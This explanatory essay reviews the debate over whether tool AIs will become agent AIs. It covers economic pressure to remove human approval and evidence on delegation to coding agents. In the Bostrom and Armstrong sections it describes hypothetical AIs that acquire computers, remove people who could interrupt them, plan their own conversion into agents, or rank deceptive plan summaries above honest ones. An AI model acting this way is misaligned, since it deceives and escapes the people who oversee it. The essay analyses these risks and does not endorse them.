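# Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" and the debate over pressure toward agentic AI

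## What tool AI and agent AI mean

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes research essays on his website, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) that AI systems that only inform people will lose out to ones that act. In his view, the ability to act makes an AI worth more to its users and better at learning and inference.

A "tool AI" reports an answer or a plan and leaves every action to a human. An "agent AI" chooses actions and carries them out itself. Gwern argued against a proposal to build only tool AIs for safety. The reasoning behind the proposal was that an AI that cannot act can do nothing its users have not approved. One of his examples of a tool AI is a system that learns from a large set of chemical structures which ones were useful drugs. Researchers could ask it about new structures, but doctors would still run the trials and decide what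 to give patients.

Engineers would train that drug classifier by supervised learning, in which they give a system a fixed set of examples with the correct outputs attached and adjust it until it reproduces those outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system learns by trial and error, and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Nobody has to know the correct output in advance, as long as somebody can score the result. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used both methods. It first learned to predict human players' moves from records of their games, then played against itself with victory as the reward. Gwern says the second stage took it from professional to superhuman strength. Supervised learning corresponds only loosely to tools, and RL to agents. Engineers can use RL to train a system that only answers questions, and they can teach a robot to move by having it copy recorded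 examples.

### Karnofsky's definition

The distinction became prominent through Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it, and one of his objections was that its staff simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. (Karnofsky posted the piece on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Gwern's page has May 2013, which cannot be right, because the post carries an update from September 2012.)

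He described the two kinds of system as two short procedures. A tool works like this:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data set D.
2. Report the calculation to a person in readable form: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well on P.

And an agent like this:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data set D.
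2. Execute A.

All of the intelligence is in the first step, which is the same in tools and agents. Karnofsky therefore reasoned that programmers can choose the tool's second step over the agent's wherever they can separate the two steps, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software. His main example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered aloud on television, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

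Karnofsky concluded from this that the tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. His first reason was that practically all software so far can run as a tool. His second was an intuition, which he said he did not hold with high confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He acknowledged that some routes to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, would rule out a tool mode.

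In Karnofsky's definition, the data set D is fixed. Apart from a few simple actions that its programmers have cleared beforehand, the tool does not collect more data itself. If more data would help, it reports this and explains how to collect it. Karnofsky expected people to relax this restriction over time, dropping particular human checks once experience had shown them to be unnecessary. Gwern challenges the restriction in his second argument, that a system which picks its own data learns better.

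Karnofsky later became less confident in tool AI. In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In the longer document behind it, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that RL seemed to be a framework in which an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He did not give up on tools entirely, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben West (2023) asked Effective Altruism Forum readers how the dispute had turned out. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could.

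Tool AI is easy to confuse with oracle AI, a system confined to answering questions and often imagined as having its own goals, which the confinement holds in check. Karnofsky insisted that the two are different. An oracle in this sense is either a hostile mind kept confined or a mind carefully designed to "wish" to be helpful, whereas a tool has no wishes. The worries about oracles that Gwern collects from the philosopher Nick Bostrom show why this difference might matter. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Either strategy would help only a system whose score accumulates across many questions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A commenter on that piece said, roughly, that an oracle benefits from answering questions in general,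 while a tool only reports which plans score highest on the question at hand.

### Three senses of agency

Much of the argument over what counts as an agent comes from using one word for several properties. A system can have agency in the sense that it

1. acts without human approval at each step,
2. chooses what to compute, look at or learn from, or
3. pursues goals in the world over a long period.

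These come apart in practice, as some ordinary cases show.

| System | (1) Acts without approval | (2) Chooses what to compute or look at | (3) Pursues long-term goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No, the driver drives | A little, in deciding which routes to explore | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Partly, in deciding what on the road needs attention | Hardly; the goal lasts one trip |
| Chatbot that only replies in text | No | Partly, if it can decide how long to reason or what to search for | No |
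| Coding agent | Usually | Yes, in deciding which files to read and which tests to run | For the length of the task |

Some of these entries are debatable, and the coding agent's first entry can depend on a setting, because the same program may ask its user before every command or before none. But the table's distinctions do resolve some disputes. In the comments on Armstrong's later post *Tools want to become agents* (2014), one reader denied that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, is an agent, arguing that a machine that does what its designer built it for shows no sign of wanting anything. Another replied that it is a textbook case of an agent in AI. The first reader meant something like sense 3 and the second meant sense 1, and a Roomba is an agent in sense 1 but not in sense 3.

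Gwern's argument about economic value concerns sense 1, and his argument about intelligence mostly concerns sense 2. The fear that led people to propose tool AI is largely about sense 3. An argument that establishes pressure towards one kind of agency therefore needs a further step to apply to another.

### Google Maps as a "secret agent"

Gwern thinks Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, counts against his argument. Driving directions are useful only if people follow them, and when many drivers do, the traffic changes. Google Maps then computes new routes from data about traffic that its earlier routes helped create. The result can be worse for everyone. In Braess's paradox, opening an extra road can lengthen every trip because each driver takes whichever route looks quickest for them. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of worsening traffic in this way, especially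 in Los Angeles.

The other half of his case is about Google itself, which profits when people use its maps and see its advertisements. Gwern assumes that Google constantly runs A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users, to find out what increases use. Together these have the parts of a reinforcement learner: a reward (usage and revenue), actions (the variants, tried partly at random), and feedback from a world that the system observes only in part, through phones and users' reports. Gwern concludes that Google designed a tool, but that in its commercial setting the tool has evolved into an agent with a hidden reward function, a "secret agent".

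Karnofsky had a partial answer ready in 2012, when he remarked that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions whatever. That answer is too quick for this case, I<br>

think, because selection by usage figures is something Google actually does on Gwern's account, and not a pattern that an onlooker reads into the software afterwards. Still, Gwern infers the tests and does not document them, and a good deal depends on where one draws the edge of the system. The program that ranks routes for a single query remains a tool. The larger arrangement of program, company and drivers experiments and adapts (sense 2), and arguably pursues revenue for years (sense 3), but people supply most of that agency. Engineers decide which variants to keep, and drivers turn the wheel. It comes closest to sense 1 where drivers follow the directions without thinking.

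### Whether agency can arise from within

The "want" in Gwern's title is a metaphor. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe a tool program as wanting something, and Gwern's argument is compatible with that objection. Gwern locates the pressure outside the software, in users, companies and armies that prefer systems that act, and in researchers who get better results by letting a system make choices. Bostrom and Armstrong claim instead that a tool's own workings could lead it to behave like an agent or produce one.

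In *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages that Gwern quotes at length, Bostrom argues that software built as a tool could end up acting like an agent. Suppose a programmer writes a formal test of success and leaves the software to search for anything that passes it. On a hard problem, good software will also have to plan the search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It will favour plans that are likely to find a solution in time. Such a plan might begin by acquiring more computers or removing anything that could interrupt the search, including people. Bostrom expects software to find plans like these only once it is very capable. Carrying one out could be catastrophic, even though nobody meant to build an agent. He thinks it would be better in that case to build an agent on purpose, so that the programmers can see which criteria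 will determine what it does.

Software has to execute a plan for conducting a search in order to search at all, so "puts one into action" can apply even to Karnofsky's tool, which only reports to the user. Neither of Karnofsky's two procedures includes a human at that point. Only the limits on the machine's access then keep the search from affecting the outside world. However well it reorders its search, a solver on an isolated computer cannot rent a server, but one with an internet connection and a budget might.

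Gwern says he found this worry mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, yet it could play the part of an agent convincingly. This is evidence that agent-like behaviour can arise without anyone designing it. GPT-3 picked it up from text written by people, who are agents, whereas in Bostrom's account it comes from an intelligent search for plans.

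In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, which is intelligent and perhaps able to improve itself. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be some form of "turn me into an agent with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the AI becomes more intelligent. The plan might do this indirectly, by having people copy the software into an agent's design or by arranging things so that they keep coming back for advice and following it.

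One commenter objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent is already an agent. Armstrong replied that it might be a tool that only lists plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top. He is right under the definitions used here, because tools can work out plans and report them. Another reader proposed telling the AI to do some finite task and stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains, and that anyone who could write a properly bounded goal would have already solved most of the safety problem. The reader said that he did so every time he used Google Maps. That is true of Google Maps, but as another commenter observed, Google has narrowed the search by hand, and doing that safely for open-ended problems is the hard part.

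In the more alarming form of the argument, the tool deceives people. Armstrong imagines two descriptions of the same plan to give the AI resources and freedom, one honest and one headed "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". The honest version would fail because someone would object, so the AI ranks the other one higher and ends up lying without intending to. This happens only if the ranking accounts for how people will react to the description. A tool that scores each plan as if people had knowingly carried it out would give the plan the same score under either description. Armstrong replies in *Tools versus agents* that somebody still has to define a good summary, and that a standard such as "people in the future would agree that the summary was good" brings back the incentive to deceive. He did grant tools one advantage. An agent could start on a plan to kill people one after another,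 whereas humans following a tool's instructions would grow suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would not work and the tool would not propose it. He rated a tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

Without the deception, Armstrong's tool prints a recommendation to make it an agent, and nothing more happens unless the person reading it agrees. Whether people would agree depends on what they stand to gain.

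## Why markets favour AI that acts without human approval

Gwern expects people to turn their tools into agents that act without human approval, because such an AI is worth more to them than one that only advises. His argument runs as follows:

1. Users want outcomes, and advice is only a way of getting them.
2. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or perform a step before the process continues, adds delay, cost and error.
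3. Competitors can remove that person.
4. Agents will therefore displace tools unless they are considerably worse.

In support of the first premise, Gwern points out that a trader wants profit and has no use for even excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds. Similarly, a driver wants to arrive. The premise is weaker when people also want to make the choices themselves. For example, a couple building a house would want to see the architect's drawings before it was built.

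The third premise fails wherever the law requires a person's signature. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters or the risk of somebody hacking a whole drone fleet may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure will always be there. That makes his claim hard to refute, since even a market without agents could be under pressure to adopt them. The useful evidence is what people do when they are free to stop requiring human approval.

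### Amdahl's law

The case for delay rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and s is how many times faster that part now runs. Suppose a 10-hour job consists of 9 hours of work and 1 hour of human checking, and software can do either part 100 times faster.

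| What the software does | Work | Check | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 h | 1 h | 10 h | 1 |
| The check only | 9 h | 0.01 h | 9.01 h | 1.1 |
| The work only | 0.09 h | 1 h | 1.09 h | 9.2 |
| Both | 0.09 h | 0.01 h | 0.1 h | 100 |

Once the rest of the work is automated, the human check takes 92% of the remaining time. Even infinitely fast software could not make the job more than 10 times faster while the check still took an hour. Replacing the checker would have made the original job only about 1.1 times faster, but it would now make the automated job about 11 times faster. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

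However, the law describes a single job from start to finish. A firm with many jobs can hire more checkers and let the software start the next job while the last one waits for approval. The firm then pays an hour's wages per job, but the law doesn't limit its total output. Delay is decisive only where a result loses value quickly. Software might also shorten the check. If the check took six minutes, the whole job would take a little over 11 minutes, 53 times faster than at the start, and a person would still approve the result.

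### Where people have already given way

In advanced chess, a person and a chess program play as a team, and by Gwern's account the person eventually became a burden. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to the program and winning by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, that the opposing program could exploit. People now mostly prepare openings before the game. Chess suits Gwern's argument unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the rules stay the same.

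High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade, however good their judgement. The example therefore shows only that people were slow. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American firm whose faulty trading software lost it more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. He finds this unsurprising, since no profitable firm in that business could have many people overseeing its trades, and those it has may not understand a fault in time. The case is evidence of the pressure to remove human approval and also of the losses that can follow, since someone who halted the program in its first minute would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars.

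Gwern says that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that operational pressure was turning the pilots into rubber stamps. He adds that by 2019 the Pentagon was retreating from its assurances about fully autonomous drones and discussing weapons that people would audit only afterwards. None of this shows that software chose targets better than the pilots did.

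YouTube's switch to reinforcement learning is a poor example of removing a human from decisions. The company replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained using the REINFORCE algorithm, but no employee approved each recommendation under the old system, and viewers still choose what to watch under the new one. The switch does support the first premise if YouTube counts as the user, though its viewers may have wanted a different outcome.

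Gwern also doubts that airline pilots still make flying safer, because human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. That statistic leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. The share caused by human error would also rise towards 100% if aircraft became perfectly reliable, even if pilots flew as well as before.

### When a human check is worth its cost

A slow and expensive check can still be worth keeping. It pays for itself when

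reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the check.

Suppose a human check costs $50 and cuts the chance of an error by 2 percentage points. The check saves money on average if an error would cost more than $2,500 ($50 divided by 0.02). A shop would therefore skip it for a $30 refund, while a bank would keep it for a $100,000 transfer. If waiting for the check also loses $150 of business, the threshold rises to $10,000.

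The exception for agents that are "considerably worse" therefore applies when an agent's additional errors cost more than the human check would. As AI improves, the check prevents fewer errors. If a $50 check reduces the risk of an error by only 0.1 percentage points, it is worth paying for only when an error would cost at least $50,000. A checker who adds more errors than he catches, like the later players of advanced chess, makes the results worse even if the check is free.

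The firm's choice also depends on who pays for the error. If an error costs $10,000, the $50 check saves $200 on average. But if the firm bears only $1,000 of the loss and strangers bear the rest, the check saves the firm only $20, less than it costs. Courts and regulators can correct this by making the firm pay for the whole loss. That works less well for disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

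### Tactical and strategic decisions

Eric Drexler, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Armstrong, accepts much of the economic argument where decisions must be fast, but not where they are important. He expects competition to favour direct AI control of what he calls tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and it is often unclear what would count as a good result. Drexler argues that people can benefit from AI in these decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

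Drexler cites American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People can therefore settle a policy slowly and still respond quickly under it. In an emergency, a leader could scan a short list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler thinks that handing AI decisions at higher and higher levels would increase the risks while adding less and less benefit, and he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

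Amdahl's law supports Drexler's view as long as the rest of the process is slow. If a board spends one day choosing a plan that takes a year to carry out, it adds little delay. But if AI cut that year to a day, the board would account for half of the total time, and the pressure that Drexler thinks applies only to tactical decisions would apply to the board as well. Small decisions can also add up to a strategy. When software decides every loan a bank makes, those decisions together determine the bank's lending strategy, even if its directors never chose one.

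People might also keep the authority to overrule an AI but stop using it. If the AI's first suggestion is nearly always the best, a director who overrules it will usually make things worse, and one who always accepts it will gradually forget how to judge the alternatives. Gwern compares this with drivers who follow GPS directions. Drexler answers that AI can also help overseers, by describing what a proposal would mean for people and predicting which parts they would object to. The overseer would then rely on AI for both the proposal and the check, which is less worrying if the two systems tend to make different mistakes.

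Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time they stop paying close attention. The 93% figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless.

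*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a more telling experiment. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a human reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would prevent about one accident per 7,400 commands, while the automatic reviewer would prevent about one per 1,100.

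Anthropic sells the product, and developers in a paid study may have had less to lose than people working on their own files, but the gap is very wide. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans, which removes human approval but keeps a check, as in the last row of the table above. The experiment concerns the most tactical kind of approval, where a person approves one command among many. Someone who chooses between three proposed plans once a year might read them more carefully.

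### How much people delegate

When Ben West asked in 2023 how the tool-versus-agent dispute had turned out, agents were still weak enough that readers disagreed about the basic facts. One thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another thought developers were heading for agents by default, and said this view would be proved wrong if the leading systems were still basically autocomplete in five years and nobody had coordinated to hold them back. Three years after West's question, coding agents routinely carry out long series of actions.

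Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they do it by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Part of the difference may also exist because people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

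The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models can handle more freedom than users give them. If so, the pressure towards agents faces considerable resistance, at least for now.

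Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This roughly fits the cost-of-error condition, which predicts that people will let agents act mostly where mistakes are easy to undo. But human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic suggests one possible reason, which is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the actions, and it had no information on whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

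Drexler's division between strategy and tactics appears on a small scale in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, a substantial share of the total. People presumably decide less in those runs, so these percentages probably overstate how much they decide across all use.

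It is harder to tell whether people still improve an agent's results. Anthropic compared similar sessions and found verified success in 15% of those where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and in 28% to 33% of those where the user had at least intermediate knowledge. A person who understands the problem apparently still contributes something. But among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes. Neither result comes from comparing an agent working alone with the same agent working with a person, so they can't show whether programming has reached the point that advanced chess reached around 2007.

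At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder. Yet Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes one team whose bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could also keep research from speeding up.

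Figures like these show that people delegate a lot to agents, and in some settings more than they used to, but they are weak evidence of why. Gwern argues that firms that stop requiring human approval outcompete those that keep it. But delegation would also rise without competition if people found approvals tedious or a vendor changed the default setting. Better evidence would be firms losing customers because they kept a human check, or similar firms performing differently after a law forced only some of them to keep it.

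### Safety failures and rules

AI developers have described competitive pressure more directly, often while explaining why they slowed down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) training on its latest models intended for deployment, and said its largest planned RL run was on hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring during internal use.

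Legal rules push in the same direction. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. So far, though, these measures have affected when OpenAI releases its models and what safeguards surround them, and the company has not responded to the danger by going back to tool AIs.

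Competition can also weaken a developer's own checks. OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress", but they also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and said that OpenAI's own pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They proposed that all developers show that adequate safeguards are in place before passing agreed thresholds. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but the reasoning holds regardless, because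 a developer does not lose ground to competitors by keeping a check that they must keep too.

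## Whether the ability to act makes AI more intelligent

Gwern's second claim, which he considers the more important one, is that an AI that acts will be more intelligent than one that only advises, as well as more useful. The methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which examples to study, how long to work on each and what data to collect next. He expects a system that makes these choices well to predict and understand the world better than one that can't make them. If he is right, people who build only tools will have less intelligent systems as well as slower ones.

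### The superset argument

Gwern offers what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, and it then behaves as a tool. Agents can therefore do everything that tools can do and other things besides, so that

performance of the best agent ≥ performance of the best tool.

Gwern's argument requires that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help. Where action does help, the agent must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He also admits that a reader could accept the argument and still think agent and tool AIs equally intelligent, which the "≥" allows.

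The proof compares the best possible systems, but engineers only get what their training finds within their budget. Suppose the budget covers 100 designs, drawn at random. If 10 of 1,000 possible tools are good, the engineers have about a 65% chance of drawing at least one good tool. If 100 of a million possible agents beat every tool, they have only about a 1% chance of drawing at least one of those agents.

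Real training is far more efficient than drawing lots, but every extra choice still takes data and computing power to learn. Gwern warns that the added flexibility uses up data and can make training much more expensive, and he calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He argues that agents end up ahead in the long run, and that the gap probably widens as computers and datasets grow. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of system is better on a given budget.

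### Five levels of action

Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choices made at several levels of an AI system as well as moving things in the world. He argues that a system gains by learning to make these choices at each level.

| Where the choice is | Example | What changes outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | A network takes more steps over a hard image than over an easy one | Nothing |
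| In training | A program adjusts the learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the network | Nothing |
| In choosing data | A classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat asks for more cats | Somebody labels more photographs |
| In designing the network | One network proposes the layout of another and learns from the results | Nothing |
| In the outside world | A robot arm tries a grip and improves on it | Objects move |

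The robot arm shows why Gwern thinks learning from fixed data can be hopeless. If a successful grip takes 20 movements, with five options for each, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. A dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that studied only the dataset could never learn what one looks like. An arm that repeats its best attempt so far with small changes can gradually work out how to grip.

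### What a learner gains by choosing its data

Finding a threshold on a line from 0 to 1 illustrates the gain from choosing data. Points below the threshold are labeled "no" and points above it "yes", and a learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the learner receives labels for random points, they show only that the threshold lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". The size of that gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

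A learner that picks its own points can get the label for 0.5 first, then for the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. After 10 labels, it has narrowed the threshold down to an interval of length 1/1,024. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels if the points are random and about log₂(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. An error of one in a million takes about a million labels with random points and about 20 with chosen ones.

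The gain is this large only if the labels are always correct and the learner can get a label for any point it chooses. It matters less when labels are easy to get. For example, a language model in its first stage of training learns to predict the next word of existing text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Choosing points also doesn't require any freedom to act, since Karnofsky's tool could print "please measure 0.5" and a person could measure it.

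Systems that only copy experts have a different problem, because experts rarely get into the situations that follow a beginner's mistake. Gwern mentions Go programs trained only on human games, which can respond very badly to strategies too poor for any human to have played them in those games. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how costly this can become. Suppose an imitator has a chance ε of going wrong at each step of a task with T steps, and in the worst case never recovers. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the next spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is roughly

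ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task has about 5 bad steps and a 200-step task has about 20. If the imitator recovered from every mistake immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy the following year. The imitator attempts the task, an expert notes the right action for each situation it reached, and the engineers retrain it with those answers added to its data. If the expert can recover from a typical mistake, the errors then grow roughly in proportion to T. This supports Gwern's view that a fixed set of records isn't enough, since the imitator has to act during training. But the imitator is still only copying an expert, and nobody has given it a goal of its own.

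AlphaGo is the best historical evidence for Gwern's argument, because in its second stage of training it had no expert to copy. By playing against itself, it found tactics and positions that were not in its records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Through exploration, it had clearly learned things that the human data did not contain.

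Go suits this method unusually well, though. A computer can simulate the rules exactly, play millions of games and score every one, none of which is possible for a clinical trial. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind programmer placed its stones on the board, and having a person carry out its moves did not make it play worse.

### Which kind of agency helps

AlphaGo chose what to explore, which is agency in sense 2. It did not need to act without a person (sense 1), and its goal did not extend beyond the end of the game (sense 3). Most of Gwern's other examples are similar. For instance, a network that controls how long it processes a photograph is not dangerous. Gwern's evidence therefore mostly concerns a kind of agency that supporters of tool AI had little reason to fear.

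To close the gap, he would have to show that systems can't get the benefits of sense 2 without also acquiring the other kinds. Where no simulator exists, some knowledge may be available only through action in the real world, and the useful experiments may be too many or too quick for people to approve. This would link sense 2 to sense 1. Training might link it to sense 3. A system rewarded for the results of projects that last for months has to keep pursuing an aim through many setbacks, and it may also do so in situations its engineers never intended.

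A good test would compare systems that have the same training budget and differ only in their freedom to act, or only in whether they receive long-term rewards, and measure how well each answers questions after training. If the restricted system did much worse, restricting AI for safety would make it less intelligent. The threshold example and AlphaGo's match can't settle this, because in both a person could carry out the actions without making the system any less intelligent.

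### Barak's "intelligence forklift"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubted in 2023 that AI's intelligence came from agency. He compared language models to an "intelligence forklift". Developers had used 99.9% of the computing power to train a model to predict the next word of existing text, and only a light "adapter" on top turned it into a chatbot or an agent. Training on that scale takes trillions of small adjustments, which would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak agreed that people would build agents and find them useful. He thought that tools and agents would specialise, with very large static models doing most of the demanding work.

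The share of computing power spent on a stage of training is a poor measure of how much that stage adds to intelligence, because a short final stage can matter a great deal. The 99.9% figure has surely fallen as well, since developers now do much more RL. Barak's main point still holds despite both objections. An agent built on a language model gets most of its knowledge of the world from prediction, and Gwern's argument gives little reason to expect that. One reader replied to Barak that training on many difficult tasks tends to produce both agency and a good understanding of the world. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the understanding depends on the agency.

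Gwern argues that even AI built as a tool has some agency, because a model trained on human text learns to imitate agents, as GPT-3 did. His essay therefore counts imitation as a form of reinforcement learning on fixed records. In a LessWrong comment some nine and a half years after Karnofsky's post, he described agency as the default in capable systems and hard to keep from "leaking" into them, so engineers can't assume it is absent just because they didn't build it in.

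In another LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that language models have no discernible wish to change the world, and that they "react to stimuli, then go silent again". This is a fair description of a model without long-term goals of its own, but it is compatible with Gwern's point that the model can play an agent when asked. A developer can keep such a model running by putting it in a loop, and let it act by giving it a command line.

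### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning (RL) to train language models to reason, which allows a more direct test of Gwern's claim. In the usual method, RL with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers agree that this raises scores but dispute whether the model learns anything new or only becomes more reliable at what it could already do.

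*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL by giving them many tries at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. With one try, the RL-trained models did better. With dozens or hundreds of tries, the original "base" models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of hard quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries.

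Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in one test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also assigned high probability to the RL-trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced those solutions themselves. During one training run, the success rate with a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 tries fell.

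How much this weakens Gwern's argument depends on what counts as ability. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Raising the 1% to 50% only lifts that chance from 92% to almost 100%, but it makes the model far more useful to someone who can't check 256 answers. Judged by success within 256 tries, RL makes the model more reliable, which most users would call more intelligent, but does little or nothing to expand the range of problems it can solve.

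Yue and colleagues did find that distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve. In distillation, engineers train a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's solutions. This is supervised learning, which belongs on the tool side of Gwern's contrast, but the stronger model in their test, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with RL. They also suspect that RL fell short because the models had too little chance to explore and to interact with an environment over many turns, in which case the remedy would be to give models more agency.

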